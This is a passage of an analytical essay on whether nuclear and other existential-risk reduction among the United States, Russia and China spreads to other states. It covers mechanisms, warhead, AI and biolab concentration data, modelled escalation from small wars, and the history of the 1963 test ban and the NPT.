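# Whether reducing risk among a few powerful states lowers risk elsewhere

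## What the claim says and how it could work

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. A disaster that kills millions but falls short of that is usually called catastrophic. Writing about man-made existential risk tends to focus on a few powerful states that build the most dangerous weapons and aim them at each other. These core states were the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and are now the United States, Russia and China.

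When core states restrain themselves, the direct effect is to reduce the danger from their own rivalries. The effect on other states is much less obvious. India and Pakistan have their own quarrel, as do the two Koreas, and a civil war in Africa may have very little to do with the United States or China. A spillover is any change in risk among other states that the core states' restraint causes. It can be positive (lower risk), zero or negative (higher risk). The cascade claim is that the spillover is positive, so reducing risk among the few most dangerous states also lowers risk among the rest.

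Restraint among a few powerful states can be worthwhile even if it doesn't lower risk elsewhere, because it still lowers the risk among those states. But someone deciding where to direct limited diplomatic effort would want to know whether working with three such states also lowers risk in Pakistan or North Korea.

### Thomson's claim and its relatives

The former British diplomat Sir Adam Thomson made the claim in a speech in London on 20 May 2023. He was then director of the European Leadership Network, a group of about 400 former officials, officers and experts who work to prevent existential conflict. His audience came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Thomson (2023) called great-power competition the greatest single driver of man-made existential risk. He argued that great powers invent the risky technologies and are the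 states most likely to deploy them, that their confrontations create occasions to use them, and that they can block any wider agreement. He thought it lucky that there are very few great powers. He said that if the United States, China and Russia reduced the existentially dangerous parts of their rivalry, "lesser risks between them" would become more manageable, and other existentially risky states would find it a lot easier to follow.

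So the claim has two halves, and the first is narrower than it looks. "Between them" means among the three. Taken literally, Thomson promised that the United States and China, having dealt with the worst dangers, would handle their smaller disputes better. He did not promise that India and Pakistan would. The broader reading, on which smaller rivalries anywhere become easier to manage, is the more interesting one, and it is close to what he wrote a month later with Paul Ingram of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In a post that opens by asking whether traction on nuclear risk is possible, Thomson and Ingram (2023) argued that three capitals could achieve major nuclear risk reduction by themselves, whereas climate talks generally have to involve everybody. A deal among the three would "change the weather on nuclear risk" and make it far easier for the other nuclear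 states to follow. (They also hoped that nuclear agreements would open the way to agreements on AI and biology. That is a spread from one technology to another, and it could fail even if the spread from state to state succeeded.)

Neither text spells out the mechanism. Thomson told his audience that he spoke as a practitioner and could not offer the analysis of an international relations theorist.

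Two claims in the speech are also in tension. Thomson said that traction on three states is enough, but then said that existential risk must come down across all nine owners of existential means, because a single holdout will stop the others from giving up their own.

The two statements are consistent if one is about making nuclear war less likely, which three states can do, and the other is about abolition, which needs all nine nuclear-armed states. A footnote to the post with Ingram suggests this reading, because it makes long-term control of nuclear risk depend on all nine agreeing to give up their weapons programmes. Abolition looks out of reach for now. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies as feeling too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence, and judges that nobody can force them to. The cascade claim therefore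 has to be about more modest restraints, such as caps, test bans, inspections and hotlines.

That reading doesn't fully remove the holdout problem, because a holdout can undermine modest restraints too. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, describes how China's refusal to discuss limits, combined with its growing arsenal, now makes even agreements between the United States and Russia harder. Less powerful states can also influence the most powerful ones. One of Thomson's own examples of success is October 2022, when by his account India, which is not one of the three powers, joined the United States and China in pressing Vladimir Putin, and he drew back from nuclear threats.

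Other authors make similar arguments, though most claim slightly less. O'Hanlon's *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world*, published by the Brookings Institution in December 2025, puts settling territorial disputes among great powers first in a four-part programme. He thinks the rest will be very difficult without progress on these disputes, and that progress would give states a better chance of jointly regulating dangerous technologies. His reason is that great powers that expect to fight each other have reason to use those technologies against each other. Stares's *Averting Major Power War* proposes that the major powers adopt "mutual assured survival", a set of rules for coexistence that includes openness about nuclear procedures, military hotlines and non-interference in each other's politics. The paper is part of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Managing Global Disorder Discussion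 Paper Series*, whose premise is that stable relations among major powers can provide the "essential foundation" for cooperation on regional and global problems.

O'Hanlon treats calm among the core states as close to a necessary condition for progress elsewhere, though it may not be enough to produce that progress. Thomson also argues that this calm makes it easier for others to act. Evidence that bad relations among the core states wreck cooperation supports O'Hanlon's view but has little bearing on Thomson's further claim.

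Much of the evidence is of that kind. The Stimson Center's *Great Powers Have Lost the Plot* (2024) blames rivalry among the three for growing disorder, and reports that 22 of the 55 armed conflicts then under way were civil wars that outside governments had joined as parties, up from four in 2002. But the count covers intervention by any foreign government, and it does not show how many of those 22 wars would have drawn in outsiders without that rivalry. Gowan (2021), in *Major Power Rivalry and Multilateral Conflict Management*, warns that tensions between major powers are not the main driver of most current conflicts, and points to fragile states, local violence and jihadi organisations. If he is right, there is a limit to how much any cascade could reduce risk elsewhere.

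### Five ways lower risk could spread

The most direct mechanism involves patrons and clients. A patron is a powerful state that arms, funds or protects a weaker state or armed movement, its client. While two patrons compete, each has a reason to keep its client fighting, because a settlement might favour the other side. When the rivalry eases, that reason weakens, and each patron can tell its client to settle or lose its supplies. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, as Gowan recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union turned to the United Nations to help end proxy wars in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Central America, with mixed success.

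This route needs a patron that is both able and willing to influence its client. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) found that the United States lacked the means to change Pakistan's calculations about India, and that China lacked the desire. It added that if China were motivated to act, it would probably use Pakistan to slow India's rise. That motive comes from China's rivalry with India, so better relations between China and the United States would not change it.

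Reductions in risk can also spread along a security chain, a series of states in which each arms against the next. *The Strategic Chain* (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017) traces one from Pakistan through India and China to the United States. Pakistan is unlikely to limit its nuclear programmes without Indian restraint. India will be very reluctant to limit its own, or to accept limits with Pakistan, without Chinese restraint. China may go on resisting limits until the United States constrains the weapons that worry it, above all missile defences and accurate long-range conventional missiles that could destroy Chinese nuclear forces on the ground. If the United States limited missile defence, China would need fewer missiles to be sure of retaliating, India would have less to match, and Pakistan would have less to fear.

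Relief can weaken at each link in the chain. If, for illustration, each state answered its rival's restraint with half as much of its own, China would return half of what the United States gave, India a quarter, and Pakistan an eighth. The real fractions are unknown and could be lower, since each state has other reasons to arm. The Chinese paper in Einhorn and Sidhu's project mentions two that American restraint would not change, which are growing wealth and a conviction, born of the century of foreign invasion, that China must not lag behind in important defence technologies. Alarm also spreads along a chain at least as readily as relief. Gregory Koblentz calls this a trilemma, which BRINK News' *Stability Threats in the ‘Second Nuclear Age’* explains as a situation in which one state's defence against a second makes a third less secure.

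In joint enforcement, rival core states agree that some restraint is in both their interests and together press other states to accept it, as when the nuclear powers backed joint sanctions and negotiations to curb the programmes of Libya, North Korea and Iran. Petrovics explains that sanctions hurt more when they cut off suppliers on several sides, and that rewards are more tempting when several powers back them. Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) discusses a theory of joint enforcement by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who hold that the superpowers colluded against the spread of nuclear weapons both to share the burden and to stop each other from taking advantage. A superpower that disciplined its friends on its own might lose them to the other side.

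Coe and Vaynman add that collusion works only if most states comply willingly, as part of a larger bargain. Two superpowers can pressure a few defiant states, but not fifty. The willing majority complies partly because it expects that its neighbours won't get the bomb either. This complicates the cascade claim, because core states can enforce a rule on others that they don't keep themselves. Joint enforcement requires them to cooperate, but it may not involve any cut in their own arsenals.

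When the great powers accept a restraint, their example and the appeal to fairness make it harder for other governments to refuse, because those governments can no longer ask why they should accept what the great powers will not. In the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), Jeffrey Knopf regards fairness as the strongest reason to expect what scholars call the linkage argument to hold. This argument is that disarmament by the nuclear powers makes other states more willing to forgo nuclear weapons or to help stop their spread. Knopf cites non-nuclear states' complaint that they face demands for tougher inspections while the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the original bargain. He expects the effect to be mostly indirect. Few states would build a bomb out of indignation, but some might decline to help enforce the rules against a state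 that did.

Last, core states leave behind agreements, hotlines and inspection methods that others can copy. Someone has to develop the first working version of a verification scheme, but later users can adopt it with less effort. Gowan describes how officials improvised as the Cold War's proxy wars wound down, and how mediation followed by peacekeepers became the standard response to civil wars that had nothing to do with the superpowers. Copying can be selective. O'Hanlon suggests that a three-way arrangement with China might borrow the transparency of the American–Russian arms treaties START and New START but leave out their equal ceilings. This is the least forceful of the five routes, because these tools help only those who want to use them.

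### Five ways it could fail or backfire

Core states may limit their rivalry in one field or place and continue it in another, often through clients. This displacement can leave other states worse off than before. Analysts called the Cold War version the stability–instability paradox, in which a nuclear stalemate would shift competition towards what was then called the Third World (Wilson Center, 2023). In that argument, the stalemate comes from fear of retaliation and requires no treaty. But an agreement that makes the core states safer could have the same result, since it lowers the chance that a clash elsewhere ends in nuclear war.

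Restraint by a nuclear-armed state can frighten allies that rely on extended deterrence, its promise to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary. An ally that doubts the promise may want weapons of its own. According to Einhorn and Sidhu's project, China privately acknowledges that American alliances in Asia have kept the allies from building nuclear weapons, while many Chinese strategists suspect Japan and South Korea of keeping the technical option open. The danger is real in principle, but Knopf's research on security guarantees suggests that warhead numbers are a poor guide to it, because allies tend to judge a guarantee by the quality of the relationship, the extent of defence cooperation and whether they are consulted. If so, a cut is much safer when Washington discusses it with Tokyo and Seoul beforehand.

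Clients can suffer from neglect as well as from rivalry. When a patron no longer needs a client, it may withdraw both protection and attention, leaving the client to fight on alone, collapse, or seek a weapon that would let it defend itself without a patron. Gowan cites Stephen John Stedman and George Downs, who found in 2002 that United Nations peacemaking succeeded where a great or regional power cared enough to supply resources, and tended to fail in hard conflicts that interested no great power. Among the failures Gowan has in mind is the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which happened when relations among the major powers were unusually good.

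Smaller states may also catch up while the leaders cut, because each reduction at the top makes parity easier to reach for states outside the agreement. Petrovics notes that China stayed out of the American and Soviet limits on the ground that its forces were far smaller, and that its present growth will soon take many of its forces beyond those limits. The Chinese paper attributes this growth to American missile defence and conventional strike weapons, together with money and prestige, none of which depends on American or Soviet cuts. The lower limits may have made it easier for China to catch up, but they don't appear to be why it is building up.

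The fairness route can also work in reverse, when other states resent rules that the leaders escape. If core states reach an understanding among themselves and then require more of everybody else, they give the others a grievance. Thomson's proposals run some risk of this. He wants the five recognised nuclear powers to build on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty with a new treaty against the spread of existential risk, and he would persuade them by warning that others will otherwise acquire the means to coerce them. A non-nuclear state could read that as a plan to keep other states out of the group of leading powers. How much such resentment matters in practice is uncertain. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) describes stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as a cause to which few object, even after what it counts as more than four decades of unequal rules.

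### Four questions for any case

With five ways for the cascade to work and five for it to fail, at least one will fit almost any sequence of events. If a small state disarms after a superpower treaty, an analyst can credit the power of example, or blame resentment if the state arms instead. A historical case therefore counts for or against the cascade claim only if four questions about it have usable answers.

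1. Did the change among the core states come first?
2. Did decision makers elsewhere cite it or respond to it?
3. Does another cause explain the outcome as well?
4. What did comparable states do that the change did not touch?

Timing alone can only rule out a causal link. If a state had already decided to disarm before the superpowers relaxed, their relaxation did not cause the decision, regardless of when the formal ceremonies took place. A state follows the core states only if it adopts a restraint because they did, so adopting one after them proves little.

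Testimony is more direct evidence of cause. Knopf observes that members of India's elite often name China's nuclear programme as a reason why India needed the bomb, which at least suggests that New Delhi took notice of what a more powerful state did. But governments may blame the great powers to justify decisions they made for other reasons, so private records from the time deserve more weight than speeches. The evidence to look for in those records depends on the route: a threat to cut off arms if a patron pressured its client, a revised estimate of the enemy if a threat receded, or a changed vote at a treaty conference if fairness mattered. Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* likewise separates the arguments about disarmament into security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology, because each implies its own test.

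The claim is most vulnerable to rival explanations. Einhorn and Sidhu's whole project was about the strategic chain, yet they still asked how far the chain prevents restraint and how far the cause lies in old conflicts, mistrust and domestic pressure. A single event can also influence the core states and everyone else at the same time. Graham Allison, interviewed in Global Neighbours' *Graham Allison Sees Mutual Deterrence Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*, credits the non-proliferation regime to the superpowers' coming close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. He may be right, but the crisis also frightened many other governments, which may have accepted restraint out of their own fear and without any lead from the superpowers. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers of Coe and Vaynman, raises a related doubt about the superpowers' motives. He gives more weight to nuclear parity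 between them and to Soviet worry about West Germany than to the causes Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

Comparing cases is the best way to test these ideas, but also the hardest, because there are only nine nuclear-armed states and they all differ. Wars are easier to compare because there are more of them. If superpower détente ended the proxy wars of the 1980s, wars with a superpower backing each side should have ended at a higher rate in the following years than wars with no superpower backing. If both kinds ended at the same rate, détente explains much less than it seems to.

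## How much of the danger a few states hold

The case for starting with the United States, Russia and China depends heavily on how much of the danger they hold. Thomson and Ingram gave figures for this in the footnotes to their 2023 post, *Part 1*. They wrote that the three states would together own over 95% of all nuclear warheads once China finished a projected expansion to 1,500. They also wrote that two states, the United States and China, arguably control the future of unaligned AI. They counted 59 laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens, half of them in four countries. Newer counts roughly support their figures on nuclear weapons and AI. Biological danger is much more spread out, and the three core states can do less about it alone.

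### Nuclear warheads

The standard public estimates come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles and so available for use, while the rest were awaiting dismantlement. The table gives their figures for usable warheads and percentages calculated from them. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

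| State | Usable warheads | Share of usable warheads | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 45.2% | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 38.0% | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 6.4% | 34 |
| France | 290 | 3.0% | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 2.3% | 120 |
| India | 190 | 1.9% | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0.9% | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0.6% | 0 |

The three core states hold 89.5% of usable warheads, or 90.9% if retired ones are counted. The post's figure of 95%, which is printed in square brackets and may have been a placeholder, is therefore too high. It would still be too high after the Chinese expansion that Thomson and Ingram had in mind. If China reached 1,500 warheads and no other arsenal changed, the three states' share would be between 90% and 92%. To hold 95% of usable warheads, they would need about 19,500, more than twice what they have now. The error does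 little to weaken the argument, since nine-tenths is still a very large share for three governments.

China's part of that share is small, though. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would equal only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. The United States and Russia also own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert. Measured by warheads, then, the nuclear danger comes mostly from those two states. China matters more for its influence on them. According to SIPRI, American advocates of larger deployments present them as a response to China's build-up.

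These estimates are uncertain, partly because governments have become more secretive and the expiry of New START in February 2026 ended a source of official data on American and Russian forces. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same totals, but it is not an independent check because the two counts share their lead researchers. The smaller arsenals are especially uncertain. North Korea may have about 60 assembled warheads and material for at least 90, and Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200. Still, no plausible error would change the general picture. If India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea each had twice as many warheads as estimated, the core states would still hold 85% of the usable total.

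### AI and laboratories

AI development is also concentrated, but in a different pair of states. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. The United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, with one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The United States and China together account for about 84%. Their share may be slightly lower, because a model whose authors work in several countries can count for each of them. A notable model isn't necessarily dangerous, because the list includes historically significant and widely cited models as well as the most capable ones.

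Computing power is a better indicator of who can build the most capable systems. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American lead looks even larger when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the leading chips' computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate would make up roughly a third of China's total computing power.

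China has a small share of the AI chips, but its best models are close to America's in quality. As of March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). So Thomson and Ingram were broadly right to treat advanced AI as a two-state matter, and chip counts alone would understate China's position.

Russia has 45% of the world's usable warheads but isn't among the countries on Stanford HAI's chart of AI models, so the "core states" for nuclear weapons and for AI are different groups. A deal between the United States and Russia could address most of the nuclear danger but very little of the danger from AI, and a deal between the United States and China would do nearly the reverse.

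AI also spreads beyond its developers more easily than a warhead, which stays in its owner's arsenal unless someone gives it away or steals it. In 2025, the second most common way of releasing a notable model was to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to use, modify and pass on. The United States and China could agree on how to build such systems and still have little control over who runs the ones already published. AI development also depends on a bottleneck outside both countries, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

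For biology, Thomson and Ingram counted 59 laboratories "in existence" at biosafety level 4, the highest grade of containment. That total was right for 2021, but it included laboratories that were planned or under construction. Gregory Koblentz explained this, and gave the source of the number, in testimony to a US congressional committee (Koblentz 2023). By 2023 the same kind of count had risen from 59 in 23 countries to 69 in 27, with 26 in Europe, 20 in Asia and 15 in North America.

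Thomson and Ingram placed half of the laboratories in the United States, Britain, Germany and India. Of these, only the United States is a core state. Most new construction is in Asia, and India alone had announced four more laboratories, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023). The report's co-author Filippa Lentzos warned in King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023) that many of the Asian countries building such laboratories scored poorly on managing the risks.

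Laboratory counts are a crude measure of biological danger, because one careless or malicious laboratory could matter more than twenty well-run ones. The counts are also three years old, and the field was growing fast. But they show that three governments couldn't solve the problem by themselves. Thomson and Ingram accepted this for biology, writing that all 23 countries would really have to agree to stronger controls. An agreement among the great powers would need to spread to other states before it did much good.

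### From warheads to deaths

The danger of nuclear war depends on how likely a war is and how much harm it would do, and neither is proportional to the number of warheads. India and Pakistan together own 3.7% of the usable warheads, yet a war between them could, by some estimates, cause one of the worst famines in history.

The best-known estimates come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. They started with the soot that burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Using climate, crop and fishery models, they estimated how much the planet would cool and how much food would be lost. They then calculated how many people each country could feed if international food trade stopped. The paper concluded that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after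 one between the United States and Russia.

On these figures, the smaller war would kill roughly two-fifths as many people as the larger one, so it would have to be only two and a half times as likely to account for the same expected number of deaths. The death tolls differ by a much smaller ratio than the warhead shares (4% and 83%) because the first few hundred burning cities cause a disproportionate share of the damage to harvests.

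But the figure for India and Pakistan depends heavily on its assumptions. It comes from the upper end of several scenarios, with 250 or more weapons whose yields are well above anything either country has tested. In the mildest scenario, with 100 weapons of about the size used on Hiroshima, Xia and colleagues put the famine deaths at about a quarter of a billion. The effect of the soot is also disputed. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from an exchange of that size and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a long global winter. Xia and colleagues took the amount of soot as given, so their work can't settle the dispute. If Reisner's group is right, the smaller war would kill far fewer people far away, and nuclear danger would again look more concentrated in the core states.

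Someone who cares mainly about existential risk has more reason to concentrate on the United States and Russia than someone who counts expected deaths. Neither war kills everyone in these models, but a loss of 5 billion people seems much more likely to end in a collapse without recovery than a loss of 2 billion. Thomson and Ingram put existential risk first, and wrote that "truly existential" nuclear risk was in the hands of those two countries alone.

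*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, asked experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave a 5% chance and the median forecaster 1%. Both groups thought a conflict between Russia and the United States or NATO was the most likely cause, and they spread the rest of the risk more evenly over the United States and China, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. These are judgements about something that has never happened, and the two groups' estimates differ fivefold. They offer tentative support for starting with the core states, but they also place a good deal of the risk in rivalries where the core states are at most patrons.

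### How small wars feed large ones

So far this accounting attributes each war to the states that would fight it, but a war between great powers can begin as a war among other parties. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine that possibility for a world with increasingly capable AI. They use "non-great-power conflict" to cover civil wars, proxy wars, wars involving armed groups, and wars in which at most one side is a great power. Their null hypothesis is that such conflicts are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than great-power conflict. Their alternative is that the two are within a factor of ten of each other in importance.

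Kempkey and colleagues break the alternative into three hypotheses: smaller conflicts may increase the likelihood of great-power war, the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and the expected harm from humans losing control of advanced AI. The first bears most directly on the cascade claim, and they offer two multiplicative models of it.

Model A follows a single war step by step:

*Risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join on opposite sides × chance that this escalates × chance that de-escalation fails*

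Suppose, with invented numbers, that one suitable small war breaks out each year, that great powers take opposite sides in 20% of them, that 10% of those produce serious pressure to fight directly, and that attempts to calm things down fail one time in ten. The product is 0.002, or one great-power war every 500 years by this route. (The authors write the result as a probability given that a small war has occurred. Since they also multiply by how often such wars occur, it makes more sense as a yearly rate.)

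The core states partly control the last three factors. They can stay out of a local war, keep their forces apart, and maintain hotlines. Local peacemaking mostly reduces the first factor. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result, so the choice between core-state measures and local peacemaking would have to depend on cost and feasibility.

Model B describes a slower process, in which many small wars together worsen relations among the great powers:

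*Risk of great-power war = instability effect × normal rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war*

The instability effect equals 1 if smaller wars don't change the risk and exceeds 1 if they raise it. If it were 1.2, again an invented number, smaller wars would account for a sixth of all the risk in the model, because the total would be 1.2 instead of 1. The extra risk might come from distrust over who is arming whom, clients changing patrons, disinformation, or new weapons proven in smaller wars. None of these requires a particular local war to escalate, so a world with many minor wars could score low on Model A and high on Model B.

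Kempkey and colleagues see several examples of the direct route. A clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal could bring in the United States through its defence treaty with the Philippines. India and Pakistan now have great-power backers on opposite sides, and at least six outside states have supported parties to Sudan's civil war. In 1973, war in the Middle East led the United States to raise its nuclear alert during a period of supposed détente, so better relations between the superpowers had not removed the risk that a regional war would draw them in.

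The obvious objection is that the Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The paper argues that a low result in Model A may reflect excellent de-escalation rather than weak pressure to escalate. It cites 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. It also cites a study of 58 cases in which great powers had promised to defend allies, where the promise failed to deter the adversary 41.4% of the time.

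That answer is only partly convincing. Most false alarms have nothing to do with proxy wars, so they show that the superpowers were in danger but not that small wars were the cause. But a record of no escalations is less reassuring than it sounds. If there were 40 independent proxy wars and none escalated, the true chance per war could still have been as high as about 7%. And the record is zero only for the two superpowers. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea, so if China counts as a great power in 1950, at least one local war became a great-power war.

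Proxies can also keep great powers from fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues point to eastern Ukraine, where Russia pursued its aims through local forces from 2014. The sharp escalation with NATO came after Russia abandoned that approach in February 2022. If so, deeper involvement doesn't always raise the chance of escalation, and the factors in Model A aren't independent. Kempkey and colleagues judge it only "somewhat likely" that the direct route will make great-power war more probable, and they think the increase may be small. They are more confident that smaller wars damage relations among great powers. They also expect faster arms racing, but are least sure that it would end in war.

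They estimate the expected harm from terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts, the chance of success and the severity. They judge that more small wars would probably increase this harm, mainly because fighters learn practical skills in war zones and because AI helps with planning. Their example of such learning is suggestive at best. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but that growth came before the reports of cartel members seeking drone training in Ukraine. They don't model loss of control, but suggest that governments and armed groups in desperate wars might deploy unreliable AI systems and give them too much authority.

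The paper concludes that the null hypothesis is "poorly supported" for great-power war and terrorism, and that loss of control needs further work. This result is weaker than it may appear. The paper never estimates the risk of great-power conflict, so it can't show whether the risk from smaller conflicts is within a factor of ten of it. Its probabilities concern the direction of each effect, not the size. Even if small wars almost certainly make great-power war more likely, the increase could be only 1%. The paper also leaves out interactions between the routes, may count the spread of AI capabilities twice, and assumes that smaller states and armed groups will get powerful AI.

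The point that risk can spread from small wars to large ones still holds, although the cascade claim describes risk spreading from large wars to small ones. Both could happen at once, and a sensible choice about where to work has to allow for that.

### A worked example

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let the risk from the core states' own rivalries be T = 80 and the risk from all other rivalries be S = 20, so that the total is 100. Some diplomatic effort cuts T by 10%. Let the spillover be the percentage by which S falls for every 1% fall in T. With a spillover of 0.5, S falls by 5%, and the risk removed is

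0.1 × (80 + 0.5 × 20) = 9

Eight of those nine points are the direct effect. The cascade contributes one.

Now suppose that the same effort, spent on the smaller rivalries, would cut S by 30%. If nothing travels upward, that removes 0.3 × 20 = 6, and starting at the top is better. But if T falls by 0.2% for every 1% fall in S, because fewer small wars means fewer chances for the great powers to collide, the effort removes

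0.3 × (20 + 0.2 × 80) = 10.8

and starting with the smaller rivalries is better. In general, an effort that cuts T by a fraction *a* removes *a*(T + *s*S), where *s* is the downward spillover. One that cuts S by a fraction *b* removes *b*(S + *u*T), where *u* is the upward effect. With the numbers above, the two options tie when *u* is 0.125.

A small upward effect matters a lot because it acts on the large share of danger that the top states hold. Raising *s* from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.2 points to the first option, while raising *u* by the same amount adds 2.4 to the second. The assumed cuts of 10% and 30% matter just as much, and nobody has measured them for real diplomacy. If the effort spent on smaller rivalries cut S by only 10%, it would remove 3.6 points even with the upward effect, much less than the same effort would remove if spent on the top states.

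The spillover can also be negative, for instance through displacement. If it is −1, each 1% fall in T raises S by 1%, and the first option removes 0.1 × (80 − 20) = 6, a quarter less than with no spillover.

These results depend on how much of the risk a few powerful states hold. The table shows the same calculation for three ways of dividing the 100 points, with the cuts of 10% and 30% unchanged.

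| Core risk / other risk | Start at the top, spillover −1 | Start at the top, spillover 0 | Start at the top, spillover 0.5 | Start with smaller rivalries, upward effect 0 | Start with smaller rivalries, upward effect 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.75 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| 80 / 20 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 18.0 |

When the core states hold 95% of the risk, starting with them is best in every column, and it hardly matters whether the cascade works, fails or backfires. When they hold half, a spillover of −1 cancels the gain. So the more concentrated the risk, the less the case for starting with the core states depends on a cascade. The direct effect alone can justify starting there if the main concern is extinction through nuclear war, because the United States and Russia hold most of that risk. If the concern is engineered pathogens,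 or famine after a regional nuclear war, the core states' restraint needs to spread.

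## The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Less than a year later they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, and in 1968 they sponsored a treaty in which nearly every other state has since promised not to build them. This sequence fits the cascade claim, since the two most dangerous states eased their rivalry and others then accepted restraints. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because both superpowers kept arming and used threats as well as persuasion to get others to sign.

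### From Cuba to two treaties

Diplomats had discussed a test ban since the late 1950s but could not agree on verification. Seismometers couldn't reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and Moscow would not accept as many inspections on its territory as Washington wanted. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to ban only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. American, British and Soviet ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect that October. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground testing stayed legal, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

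The ban was partly aimed at other states. Siracusa's *Eight Pillars of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime* counts efforts to ban testing among the main supports of non-proliferation. A newcomer that respected the ban would have to test its first bomb underground, which is harder and more expensive. France, which had been testing since 1960, and China, which was about to start, both refused to sign. During the Moscow talks, Kennedy told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, so this early attempt at joint enforcement failed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

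States without nuclear weapons asked for a broader treaty before the superpowers wanted one. Ireland began calling for it in the 1950s, but Washington and Moscow started drafting only in the mid-1960s, after they had worked out how widespread proliferation would affect them (Gibbons 2021). A large obstacle was the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries. It would have given West Germans a role in handling American weapons, which Soviet leaders found intolerable. Watkins, in *The Nuclear Non-Protestation Treaty*, says the plan delayed negotiations by four years. Washington had dropped it by 1966.

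The resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides states into two classes. Those that already had nuclear weapons promised not to help anyone else get them, and to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promised never to seek them and to accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material (known as safeguards), but kept the right to nuclear energy. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, according to RANE's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at 50* (2018), and came into force in March 1970. Most countries took many years to join, as the political scientist Verdier notes in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008).

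The states whose choices mattered most behaved quite differently towards the two treaties.

| State | 1963 test ban | 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| France | Never joined | Joined in 1992 |
| China | Never joined | Joined in 1992 |
| India | Signed and ratified in 1963 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | Signed in 1963, ratified in 1988 | Never joined |
| Israel | Signed in 1963, ratified in 1964 | Never joined |
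| West Germany | Signed in 1963, ratified in 1964 | Signed in 1969, ratified in 1975 |

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also stayed out of the NPT at first, and all three had active weapons programmes. An essay on the history site Bunk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) reviews work by the historian Roland Popp, who similarly thinks the treaty made a difference but had a limited effect at first. Any effect the superpowers' agreement had on the rest of the world therefore came slowly.

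### Why two enemies would police the same rule

Coe and Vaynman devised their theory of joint enforcement to explain the NPT. The theory combines two older accounts of the treaty. In one, the NPT is a grand bargain in which most states give up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. In the other, it is a cartel in which the nuclear powers force an unequal rule on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman use a game-theoretic model to argue that neither the bargain nor the cartel could work without the other.

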